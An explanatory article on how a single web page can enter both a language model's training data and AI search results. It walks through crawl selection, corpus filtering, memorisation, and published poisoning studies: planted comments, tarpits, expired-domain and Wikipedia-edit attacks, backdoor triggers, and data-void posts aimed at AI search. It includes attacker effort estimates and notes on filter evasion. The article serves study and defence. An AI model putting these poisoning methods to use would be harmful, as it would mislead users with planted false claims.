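# Shared web sources behind language-model training data and live search indexes

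## What a model remembers and what it looks up

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a factual question in two ways. It can rely only on its weights (also called parameters), the very large set of numbers adjusted during training. What a model can state this way is called its *parametric memory*. Alternatively, the software around the model can first search the web and add the text of a few pages to the model's input, next to the question. Answering with documents fetched at question time is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG.

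A model's training data and its search results both come largely from the public web, so the same page can appear in both. For example, a page about a small town might wrongly say that the town's bridge opened in 1911. A company trains a model on text that includes the page. Later, someone asks the model about the bridge with web search switched off, and it answers 1911. To check, she switches search on and asks again. The search returns the same page, and the model answers 1911 with a link. She is now surer of the date because the model's memory and a published source seem to confirm it independently, but both answers came from the same page.

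Several things have to happen before a page can mislead anyone in this way. A page can appear in a crawl without ending up in the text a model trains on, and it can be in that text without the model retaining its content. Whether the page appears in a search engine's results is a separate matter.

### From web page to weights

A *crawler* is a program that fetches web pages automatically, finding many of them by following links from pages it has already fetched. Search companies and AI companies run their own crawlers, and the Common Crawl Foundation runs one whose results anyone can download. Roughly every month, the foundation publishes a *crawl snapshot*, a dated archive of the pages fetched in one period. In *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), all fetched between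 August 7 and August 20. About 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to Common Crawl, so its crawler had visited around two thirds of them before. Snapshot sizes vary. Common Crawl lists 2.61 billion pages for October 2025 and 1.97 billion for March 2026. The bridge page could be in a dozen snapshots, one, or none.

Before training on a snapshot, developers extract the readable text from each page, discard what they do not want and remove duplicates. What remains is the *training corpus*. OpenAI says it excludes sites known for spam or for collecting personal data, removes duplicate content, and then runs a second filter that its privacy engineers built. The resulting datasets contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*. Corpora with public contents depend almost entirely on Common Crawl.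 *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb.

In *pretraining*, the model repeatedly predicts the next word of a text, and the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The guesses are close to random early in training and improve over millions of sentences. On the bridge page, the gap comes after "the bridge opened in", and the adjustment makes 1911 a little more probable there. OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies" of training data. This is a fair description of the mechanism, since no step saves a copy of the page,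 but it is a bit too reassuring about the outcome. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that language models memorize a significant amount of their training data, and that larger models memorize more.

A model's weights do not record where a claim came from, so the person asking about the bridge cannot trace the remembered answer, 1911, to a web page. If she asks the model for its source, the reply is also a prediction. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) lists poor attribution among the limits of parametric memory, along with staleness and hallucination (fluent invention).

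### Fetching pages at question time

RAG got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They took a text generator with 400 million weights and attached what they called a *non-parametric memory*: a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. For a question $x$, a retriever scores the passages by relevance and keeps the best few. The generator then works out how probable an answer $y$ is given the question and each passage $z$, and the system adds these up, weighted by relevance:

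$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, this system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time. A model with 11 billion weights and no access to documents matched it 34.5% of the time. Lewis and colleagues could also update the system's answers by swapping in a newer copy of Wikipedia, without retraining.

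AI search products apply the same idea to the web, usually without that exact formula. Instead of a copy of Wikipedia, they use a *search index*, the continuously updated store of pages that a search engine can return. Google works in three stages, crawling, indexing and serving, and doesn't guarantee that any page will get through any of them. When it finds several pages with similar content, it groups them and picks one, the "canonical" page, to show. For its AI answers, Google retrieves pages from this index with its ordinary ranking systems, and its model may issue several related queries at once, a technique Google calls query fan-out. ChatGPT works similarly. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, it sometimes relies on other search providers, and when it does, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after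 the first results come back. OpenAI also warns that results and citations can be outdated or wrong.

A model can still answer from memory when search is on. In the experiments of Lewis and colleagues, when none of the retrieved passages contained the right answer to a Natural Questions item, the system still answered correctly in 11.8% of cases. In another test, the system was writing the title of Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* and stopped depending on any particular passage after the first word, because the generator could complete the title from its weights. So when a model answers 1911 and links to a page, the answer may come more from its weights than from that page. Finding out what the model remembers about the bridge requires asking with search off.

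### A dated snapshot and a live index

Changes to the bridge page after the August 2026 crawl ends don't affect that crawl's archive or the weights of a model already trained on it. OpenAI describes each new generation of its foundation models as trained from scratch on a new dataset, so an error learned in pretraining can easily last until a new model replaces the old one. Later training might correct the error, but probably not if it concerns a minor bridge.

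A search engine's crawler, by contrast, keeps going back, but a "live" index can still be out of date. Google tells site owners in *AI features and your website* that a fresh crawl of a page can take from several days to several months. Suppose the town's historian corrects the year tomorrow. Until the index is updated, both it and the model's memory will still have 1911. After that, the model's memory will disagree with the source, and a careful user would notice. If a page goes up after a developer has collected a model's training data, users of that model can find it only through search. For a single false claim to come back by both routes, the page or a copy of it has to be available to a crawler when the training data is collected and still be in the index when a user searches, perhaps a year or more later.

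Snapshots and indexes also hold different pages. *ClueWeb22* (Overwijk, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) contains 10 billion pages from a commercial search engine's index, chosen by how likely each page was to satisfy someone searching. It excludes the "super tail", the majority of the web that crawlers discover but searchers barely visit, because the quality there was low. A page can therefore appear in a broad crawl and have almost no chance of appearing in search results.

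*Overlap* is the share of pages, sites, texts or claims in a search index that are also in a crawl or training corpus. An overlap figure means little unless the reader knows which of these was counted and what total it was divided by. Suppose a second site copies the bridge page word for word, and the index holds the copy while the corpus holds the original. Comparing web addresses would show no overlap, but comparing texts would show a complete match.

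### Crawled, trained on, remembered

Graf and colleagues provide a decent estimate of how often crawled reader comments reach a training corpus. In a simulation, they replaced existing comments on pages from a Common Crawl snapshot with their own, then ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with a surviving comment passed the filters for quality, language and so on. Together, these rates give an *inclusion probability* of about 4%, meaning the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in a given training corpus. (Here it covers only comments on pages that Common Crawl has already fetched. The paper's headline figure is 0.13% because it also counts the large majority of pages, where Graf and colleagues detected no comments.) Pages with ordinary comments passed the filters only slightly more often, at 7.2%,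 so the low rate has little to do with the filters detecting suspicious text. The result shows that a text can be crawled and still be unlikely to enter a training corpus, but 4% is not an estimate for the bridge page, because a well-kept page of local history would probably pass more often than a comment thread and other companies filter differently.

Much is also lost between corpus and memory. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models, with up to one billion weights, on English Wikipedia only, for between one and six passes through the text. The models correctly answered 7.4% of questions testing knowledge found in Wikipedia, but 66% of those where the subject and the answer often appear together in the text. The models also recalled facts better when the text named the subject than when it used "it" or "the team". Today's leading models are far larger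 and recall much more, but the general pattern is the same. *Co-LMLM* (2026) sums up earlier work as finding that recall grows with model size and with how often the model has met the fact, which leaves rare facts, such as the year a small town's bridge opened, poorly covered.

Chang and colleagues watched this happen during training. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, and slipped in passages about invented entities, such as a fictional government of Mars, which the model could not have met before. Some passages went in once, some ten times in identical form, and some ten times in different wording. After each exposure the model gave the right words a distinctly higher probability, and then, as training went on with other text, the probability sank again. To measure what was left they defined *retainability*, the fraction of the gain that survives $t$ training steps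 after its peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\ell_{\text{peak}+t} - \ell_{\text{before}}}{\ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the right words, "before" means before the first exposure, and the peak is the highest value after the last one. $R$ starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the whole gain is lost. Forgetting followed a power law in the number of training steps. Identical repeats produced a larger rise than paraphrases but also faster forgetting, and by the end of the run the two were at about the same level. With paraphrases, though, the model did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on the original ones.

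A page that appears only once in training has a small effect on the model, and later training tends to erase it. The model is much more likely to remember a claim that many pages repeat in their own words. The false page in the bridge example has more influence than most pages like it would.

### Poisoning

So far, the wrong year has been an honest mistake. A *planted page* is a page, or text added to a page, that someone publishes to make AI systems repeat a chosen claim. *Poisoning* means placing false or harmful text in data that a model will train on or retrieve, and it works differently in training than in retrieval.

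Someone who poisons training data has to get a claim past the filters, and the model must then not forget it. The attacker also has to wait for a new model to find out whether the attempt worked. If it did, the claim is stored in the weights without a link or a date, and the model's owner cannot remove it by deleting a page. Poisoning a search index is quicker, because a planted page can affect answers as soon as the engine indexes it and ranks it high enough, but the effect ends when the page drops out of the results. It is also easier to catch, because the answer usually comes with a link, and search companies police it. Google, for example, treats mass-produced pages as spam if their main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses. The attacker doesn't need a website for either method, because they can plant the claim on other people's sites through *user-generated content*, meaning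 text that visitors add to a site, such as forum posts, comments and wiki edits.

### One witness or two

The person asking about the bridge is in the same position whether the error was honest or planted. The page is a *shared source*, a single page or text from which both the model's memory and the retrieved document derive a claim. How strongly her two matching answers support the claim depends on three questions that are easy to confuse.

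Nothing in the design of either route prevents the same page from entering both a model's training data and a live search index. Google tells site owners that its generative models use crawlable public content both to learn patterns and to give grounded responses. Overwijk and colleagues intended the same 10 billion pages for both retrieval and pretraining.

A web page can reach a chatbot through both its training data and a live search index, but only measurement can show how often this happens. If the overlap between indexes and training corpora is small, it matters little. If it is large, shared pages may account for a good part of the agreement that users see between a chatbot's memory and its sources.

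The usual measure of how strongly an observation supports a claim is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the model learned the year only from the page that the search later returns. Once she has read the page, the model's agreement is as probable if 1911 is wrong as if it is right, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and she should be no surer than the page alone would make her. If the model learned the year from an independent source, the ratio is higher. Most real cases probably fall between these two, and where a case falls also determines how much protection a system gets from checking retrieved text against the model's memory.

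## How a planted page reaches the training data and the model's memory

A chatbot's memory and a retrieved page can share a source only if a crawler fetched that source and it got into the training data. Common Crawl publishes what its crawler fetches and stores, and its engineers have explained in some detail how they pick pages, so a page's path is easiest to trace there. AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers fetch or store, and those crawlers could behave differently at any step.

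### Which pages get crawled

Common Crawl draws each crawl from a database of web addresses. Sebastian Nagel, one of its engineers, described the process in a reply to Thrush (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*. New addresses come from the previous crawl, from a small side crawl run just before the main one, and from sitemaps, which are files where a site lists its own pages. Common Crawl drops an address if it sees no sign of it for 13 months. Nagel told Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, that sitemaps supplied addresses from about 12 million domains, while the crawls covered more than 30 million. Many sites therefore depend on links alone, and a new page with no sitemap and no inbound link will probably never enter the database. Outsiders can't check whether a page is in the database because it isn't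 public, as Nagel explained to Stegrell (2023), in *Mixture of questions*. The database also includes addresses that Common Crawl has never tried to fetch.

No crawl can take everything, so each site gets a quota. In a reply to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, Nagel called the result a stratified sample. Each registered domain (example.org, say) is a stratum, and the domain's position in the web's link graph determines how many of its pages Common Crawl samples. The measure of position is *harmonic centrality*. For a domain $v$, Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines it as

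$$H(v) = \sum_{u \neq v} \frac{1}{d(v,u)}$$

where $d(v,u)$ is the distance between $v$ and another domain $u$, counted in links along the shortest path. A domain one link away adds 1 to the score, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and an unreachable one adds nothing. Common Crawl prefers this measure to PageRank, the better-known alternative, for resisting spam, because rings of fake sites that link to each other can inflate PageRank. The arithmetic makes the reason fairly clear. A thousand fake sites can directly add at most 1,000 to $H$, whereas a domain within four links of 30 million others scores at least 7.5 million.

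Before each crawl, software also scores the individual pages. It starts from a page's own ranking score, adds a little for every day since the last fetch (more if Common Crawl has never fetched the page), and subtracts a little for every day since a link to the page last turned up. A page that was missing or unchanged at the last visit loses points. The software skips pages below a threshold and keeps only the highest-scoring ones if a domain has more candidates than its quota allows. A small number of pages get into almost every crawl this way. Common Crawl (2026) says its crawler visits pages less and less often if they rarely change.

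Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, used 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025 to estimate how stable the selection is. They modelled the pool of domains as a permanent core that every crawl reaches plus a remainder that appears in some crawls and not others. They fitted the model in two ways, and both gave a core of about 40% of the pool. The estimate applies to domains, so a given page on a core domain can still be absent from most crawls.

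Someone who plants a page on a new, poorly linked site starts with a small quota, but obscure sites together supply most of the crawl. The August 2026 snapshot covers 33.1 million registered domains, according to Common Crawl's announcement of the archive. That is about 65 pages per domain on average, though the number varies enormously. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ranked domains by PageRank and found that the least central 99% held 70.5% of the snapshot's pages with a usable amount of text. These domains are small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, typically with a few dozen crawled pages or fewer. The site hosting the bridge page from the earlier example would be typical of this group.

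Text added to someone else's page inherits the standing of that page and its site, which may be much better than anything the attacker could build. However, the crawler has to revisit the page after the text is added, which could take a long time for an old page that never changes.

There is some direct evidence that crawlers collect deliberately bad text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that opponents of generative AI run on public websites. One is Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service that gives crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Others are *crawler tarpits*, endless mazes of generated pages that waste a crawler's time. Reddit users had disclosed eight public addresses where such tools were reportedly running. From January to June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents of tool output from three of those addresses.

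The other five yielded nothing. One site blocked AI crawlers, and another assembled its text in the visitor's browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without its content. A third returned only a message that the crawler was making too many requests. (The crawler slows down when it gets such messages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*.) The fourth served ordinary blog posts, and the fifth had no Common Crawl record. The tools' own developers ran the three captured sites, so the result is weak evidence of how an ordinary site owner would fare.

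### From a crawled page to a training corpus

Graf and colleagues, whose figures for reader comments appeared earlier, built an analysis called HALFLIFE to estimate how often planted text makes it through the remaining steps. For a given attack route (such as comments) and data pipeline (the developer's chain of extraction and filtering tools), it splits the inclusion probability $p$ into three factors:

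$$p = p_{\text{place}} \times p_{\text{extract}} \times p_{\text{filter}}$$

The first factor is the chance that an attacker can place text on a randomly chosen page. The second is the chance that the text remains after software converts the page to plain text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

Graf and colleagues estimated the first factor by scanning 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. The comments they planted in their simulation were question-and-answer texts averaging 37.5 words. Text extraction, which discards menus, navigation and other boilerplate, kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

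Three filters followed. The first applied simple rules, such as blocklists of addresses and limits on document length, symbols and repetition. The second kept a page only if a classifier gave it more than a 65% chance of being English and it contained at least two common English function words. The third used another classifier to score each page's quality and compared the score with a threshold for the page's topic. The pass rates were 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1%, which multiply to the 5.5% given earlier.

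| Step | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 crawled pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filter | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The overall inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13%. To get $n$ poisoned documents into the corpus at inclusion probability $p$, an attacker has to try $n/p$ pages, or about 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Most of these attempts would fail immediately because only about 6,300 of the pages would have comments, so an attacker who could recognise those pages in advance would need far fewer attempts.

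Other factors push the number up. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites. They edited archived copies and tested posting only on sites they had set up themselves, so their estimate leaves out moderators and spam filters. It also counts every page with comments as open to an attacker, but in a larger count of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 (23%) accepted posts without an account. Restricting the estimate to those pages would reduce 0.13% to about 0.03% and raise the 190,000 pages to roughly 800,000. The sample also consists of pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so the estimate assumes that the crawler returns after the comment appears.

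Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. This is correct but makes the threat sound larger than it is. To poison the full 0.13%, someone would have to comment on every page that has comments, or about 70 million pages in a snapshot the size of August 2026's.

The filters score whole pages, so whether a short comment survives depends mostly on the page it is on. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier ones had survived. Survival did not increase significantly, so there was apparently little left to gain from better wording.

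Advertisements failed completely as a route into the training data, though they also let outsiders put content on other people's pages at scale. Common Crawl saves a page before any of its scripts run, and most ads load only when those scripts run. Among more than a million ad slots in the archive, Graf and colleagues found no text ads, and 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders. They also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, where most ads appeared inside separate frames whose text doesn't become part of the page. Advertisers wrote none of the ad text that did become part of the page.

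### How much depends on the pipeline

HALFLIFE's 5.5% figure comes from one pipeline and from text on other people's pages. Zhang and colleagues ran 968 complete text documents from Poison Fountain through reproductions of the filters behind three public corpora. The FineWeb pipeline kept 13.0% of the documents, C4's kept 50.8%, and DCLM's kept 0.1%. For a sample of raw Common Crawl pages, the rates were 8.7%, 15.3% and 0.2%. The poisoned documents survived the FineWeb and C4 pipelines at higher rates than the raw pages partly because only 28.1% of the raw pages were in English.

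None of the pipelines removed the poisoned text for being wrong. Three annotators checked 158 of the documents by hand and found a false statement, broken logic or a similar defect in 69.6%. A single rule requiring that most words contain a letter caused most of the removals, and it removed genuine technical documentation even more often. A classifier that FineWeb's developers trained to rate educational value gave the poisoned text a slightly higher average score than ordinary FineWeb text (1.21 against 1.14). Changing one formatting detail in a rebuilt tarpit raised the text's survival rate under the FineWeb filters from 16.4% to 91.9% without changing how sensible the text was.

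The bridge page would face the same filters, and its wrong year would not affect whether it passed them. The filters can lower the number of planted pages that get in by removing pages that are badly formatted, in the wrong language or too short. Length alone excludes many pages. Across 71 snapshots from 2019 to 2026, Visokay and colleagues got at least 500 characters of text from only 58% of the captured pages.

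Deduplication removes exact and near copies, so it mainly hurts an attacker who publishes the same page many times. One tarpit in the study by Zhang and colleagues served a small pool of pages under many addresses, and its 179 captures contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two sources generated fresh text for each address or request and lost only 16 of 525 captures. Deduplication rarely removes planted comments, at least when it compares whole documents, because the surrounding pages differ. Graf and colleagues included deduplication and found that it had no effect on survival.

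Nearly all of this is reconstruction, but one case has been traced into a real corpus. The tarpit Nepenthes was online early enough for Common Crawl to capture 53 of its pages in 2025. Zhang and colleagues looked for 36 of the captured pages in FineWeb, a released corpus that anyone can search. They searched the parts that came from two of those crawls, more than 443 million documents, and found one page, which includes the text "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". Its timestamp matched the Common Crawl capture to the second. One page in 36 is 2.8%, close to the 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages that their reproduction of the FineWeb filters had kept. A single match can't confirm a rate, but it shows that text of this kind has reached a corpus that developers use, and it suggests that the reproduced pipelines are roughly right.

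### Rewriting into synthetic text

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training on them, which could plausibly remove planted text. Graf and colleagues took poisoned pages that had passed all the filters, split them into paragraphs, and asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. Whether the poison survived depended heavily on its type. Claims that one company is better than another, written as normal sentences, survived in 65.3% of 300 documents, while strings of random characters survived in 1.2%. In another type of attack, which paired harmful answers with a nonsense code word, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents and the code word in 6.7%.

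Rewriting therefore defends fairly well against attacks that depend on an exact string but poorly against false claims, because it is designed to preserve meaning. If a developer trained only on the rewritten version, the inclusion probability for a false claim in a comment would be about 0.09% instead of 0.13%. Generating several paraphrases of each page might even help the attacker, since the model would see the claim in several wordings.

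### Earlier attacks on known sources

Earlier work avoided these low odds by targeting sources certain to be in the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues studied two such attacks in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2024). Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and every developer who uses one downloads the contents again. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace its contents. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, about $60 worth of expired domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images.

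The second attack was to edit Wikipedia. A snapshot keeps whatever is on the page when it is taken, so a false edit that volunteers remove after an hour can still be in the archive if the snapshot was taken during that hour.

These results are now mostly of historical interest for the route this section describes. Common Crawl archives the pages themselves, so buying a domain today doesn't change old snapshots. Wikipedia also makes up a tiny share of the documents in a modern corpus. The point about timing still applies to any page that a crawler visits only occasionally.

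### Why 250 documents is the wrong number for a false fact

A page can enter the training corpus without entering the model's memory. The most often cited figure on this comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Graf and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both report its finding that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and that the number hardly depended on the size of the model or the dataset. Before this, it was natural to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, which would have made the attack harder as datasets grew.

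A *backdoor* is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, usually a string that normal text would never include. The trigger's rarity probably explains a good part of the result. If the trigger occurs nowhere else on the web, the poisoned behaviour follows it every time it appears in training, and the trillions of other words include no examples to counteract that pattern.

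Planting a false fact about a real subject differs from planting a backdoor because the model has to repeat the fact in reply to ordinary questions, in any wording, without a trigger. The false fact also has to compete with whatever else the corpus contains on the subject. If thousands of pages give the right date for a famous bridge, 250 pages with a wrong date would probably do very little, but 250 might be enough for an obscure bridge that almost nobody has written about. The backdoor experiments don't show what would happen in either case, so the calculation of 190,000 pages is best read as an estimate of the effort needed to plant a backdoor through comments. Even that estimate is optimistic for the attacker if the developer rewrites the data, since few code words survived paraphrasing.

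### What planted opinions did to small models

An experiment by Graf and colleagues comes closer to planting a belief. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on web text from Dolma 3. To poison a model, they added to its training data 40 short question-and-answer texts that favoured one company over a competitor (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna), repeated until they made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all training tokens.

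The test used 20 statements that had not appeared in training and checked whether the model assigned each one a higher probability with the favoured company's name in it than with the two names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. The unpoisoned models scored between 52% and 55%, and the models poisoned at the highest rate scored between 71% and 74%.

The models then went through *instruction tuning*, a second round of training on example conversations that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This round contained no poison and removed most of the effect, with a greater reduction in the larger models. At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

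Even these low poison rates involve a lot of text. The models trained on about 40 tokens per weight, so the largest one saw roughly 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000 tokens. At about 50 tokens per planted text, that is about 10,000 insertions, or 40 times the 250 documents in the backdoor result. The table applies the same rough arithmetic to some of the runs. The shifts are in percentage points, relative to an unpoisoned model of the same size.

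| Model size | Poison rate | Insertions (approximate) | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 500 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 260 million | 0.001% | 2,000 | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 5,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 6,000 | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 10,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | 100,000 | +18.7 | +3.3 |
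| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before tuning, the shift follows the number of insertions fairly closely. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% differ by a factor of ten in both size and poison rate, but they were trained on a similar number of planted texts and shifted by a similar amount. This fits the backdoor result, where the count also mattered more than the share. The effect then levels off, and going from 100,000 insertions to a million added almost nothing to the shift.

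The results after tuning are much less favourable to an attacker. In these runs the planted texts were labelled as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which is unusual for a web comment and easy to filter out. Graf and colleagues also tested unlabelled texts, which are closest to what a reader might actually post. At the highest poison rate, these shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points before tuning and by −0.3 points afterwards, which is no effect.

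It isn't clear whether tuning erased the preference or whether it is still in the weights but doesn't show up in the chat format used for the second test. The results also may not apply to current systems, because the largest model here is very small by today's standards, and because a model can lean slightly towards a car maker such as Citroen, whereas it either produces a specific name or year, such as 1911, or doesn't.

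### What repetition implies for a single page

At HALFLIFE's rates, an attacker would have to post on about 250,000 pages to get 10,000 comments into a corpus, assuming every page accepted the comment and the crawler returned to all of them. Going by the experiment, those comments would give a small model an 11-point lean, most of which tuning would then remove. The lowest number tested, about 500 insertions, moved the smallest model by 3 points.

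A single page is far below the bottom of this range, and the studies of factual recall described earlier also suggest that one page is unlikely to be enough. Chang and colleagues saw the effect of a single exposure fade, and Gottesman and colleagues found that their models did far better on facts that appeared often in the training text. Neither group reports a threshold, and there may not be one. The number of repetitions a model needs probably depends on its size, how distinctive the claim is, how late in training it appears, and how much other text contradicts it.

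A model can train on the same page several times if the page is in several snapshots and the developer combines them without deduplicating across them. Developers also sometimes repeat parts of a corpus that they consider high in quality. A page that has been online for years on a well-linked site might reach the model a dozen times or more, but a dozen is still small compared with the counts above.

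A single page could still be enough for the largest current models, which remember much more than the models tested here. But when a model recalls an obscure claim with search switched off, the claim probably appeared many times in its training data. Repetition doesn't show that the claim is correct. Ten pages that give 1911 as the bridge's year could come from ten people who each checked the town's records, or from nine people who copied the tenth. The model would learn the year about equally well either way, and its answer would look the same to the person asking.

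## How the same page reaches a search index and an answer

A false claim on a web page can take many months to enter a model through training, but the page can change an answer through search within days. In one documented case, a paid-for post appeared in a chatbot's answer less than ninety minutes after payment.

In live search, the model doesn't need to have learned the claim in training, but the page has to rank among the few results that the system reads for a given question.

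### Discovery, crawling and indexing

A search engine can't show a page until it learns that the page exists. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 claims, published one web page about each, and later asked three AI systems about them. They put 20 pages on a domain that was more than six years old and already had links from other sites. They put another 21 on new sites and submitted the addresses to Google by hand. They also put the last 15 on new sites, but didn't submit them.

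Google indexed the first two groups within 48 hours. The 15 unsubmitted pages didn't appear in any of the 135 answers used to test them 25 days after publication. A new page without links can evidently stay out of answers for weeks, but anyone who controls a site can submit its pages, so this delay will mostly stop careless attackers.

A search engine already has the address of an existing page, so it can pick up text added there at the next crawl, unless a moderator deletes the text first. If the crawler copies a false edit before someone removes it, the search engine will replace its copy at a later visit, but a crawl snapshot will keep the edit.

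Because Google shows only one of several near-identical pages, publishing one text at fifty addresses gains an attacker little.

### Moderators and spam filters

When planted text sits on someone else's site, that site's moderators get the first chance to remove it. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, measured how hard it is for newcomers to publish on 22 platforms that AI search tools cite. They tried to open three accounts on each platform and publish up to 20 harmless posts per account. On 18 platforms, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Fifteen platforms had low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting. Reddit was among the harder platforms because new accounts need to earn a reputation score before posting and its communities are strict about deleting posts.

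Harmless posts can't show how often moderators catch false ones, and moderators sometimes miss false posts for years. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes an editor on Chinese Wikipedia who created hundreds of fake articles about Russian history that went unnoticed for over a decade, until 2022.

Automatic filters mostly respond to how a page is written. In a side analysis, Guerra and colleagues compared 894 pages that ChatGPT had retrieved with 4,153 relevant pages that it hadn't. Keyword stuffing was associated with 63% lower odds of retrieval, and asking visitors for passwords or card numbers with 57% lower odds. Accurate technical terms and concrete statistics were each associated with more than double the odds. These are correlations, but they suggest that such filters are unlikely to exclude a false page written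 like a decent encyclopedia entry.

An AI company could also filter the text its search returns. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov tested three measures of how predictable a text's wording is, which can catch planted gibberish. They compared 300 forum snippets containing planted text with 300 ordinary ones. The planted text was more fluent, so a filter against odd wording would have discarded genuine comments first. They also tried blocking eight large sites with user-generated content, including Reddit and Wikipedia. This stops attacks through those sites, and it lowered an automatic quality score for one system's reports only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. However, the score is weak evidence of whether the reports lost useful first-hand experience.

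### Ranking favours a small group of sites

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked ten AI search platforms 120 questions and recorded 17,211 citations. The share of citations that went to a platform's 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% for DeepSeek to 70.8% for Wenxin, Baidu's assistant. On average, ordinary users could publish on about eight of a platform's ten most-cited domains.

This is almost the reverse of Common Crawl, where obscure sites supply most of the pages. A planted page on an obscure site can easily be in a snapshot but has little chance of reaching an answer, at least if better-known sites cover the same question.

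Liu and colleagues tested the effect of the site directly by writing a pair of articles about each of five little-visited travel destinations. The articles in each pair were similar in structure and length but made conflicting claims. The researchers posted one on a site that the platforms often cite and the other on a site that they rarely or never cite. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited site showed up first. On the best of the other sites, it took 20 posts before any platform picked one up, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

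Posting more articles on a favoured site seems to increase citations, with diminishing returns. The ten platforms produced 24 citations for an invented topic with one article on Sohu, a Chinese news portal, and 128 for another topic with 20 articles there. Each number of articles had its own topic, so part of the difference may come from the topics.

Pages on the established domain used by Guerra and colleagues also appeared more often overall, in 56% of the relevant answers compared with 29% for the new sites submitted by hand. In ChatGPT, however, the new sites appeared more often, at 43% compared with 38%. An attacker without an old domain may therefore be at little disadvantage on some systems.

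### One question, several searches

In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) studied how much depends on the searches that an AI system writes for itself. They collected AI systems' answers to 651 questions about home internet in the United States every day for 90 days, then replayed the questions through the AI companies' APIs to see which searches each system ran and which pages came back. The systems wrote new searches for every answer, even when the question was the same.

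ChatGPT cited only pages that its search had retrieved. Among pages on the same website, differences in retrieval explained 32% of the variation in how often ChatGPT cited them, while page properties such as length, headings and summary boxes explained 2.8%. A planted page can fail just because the system words its searches differently than the attacker expected.

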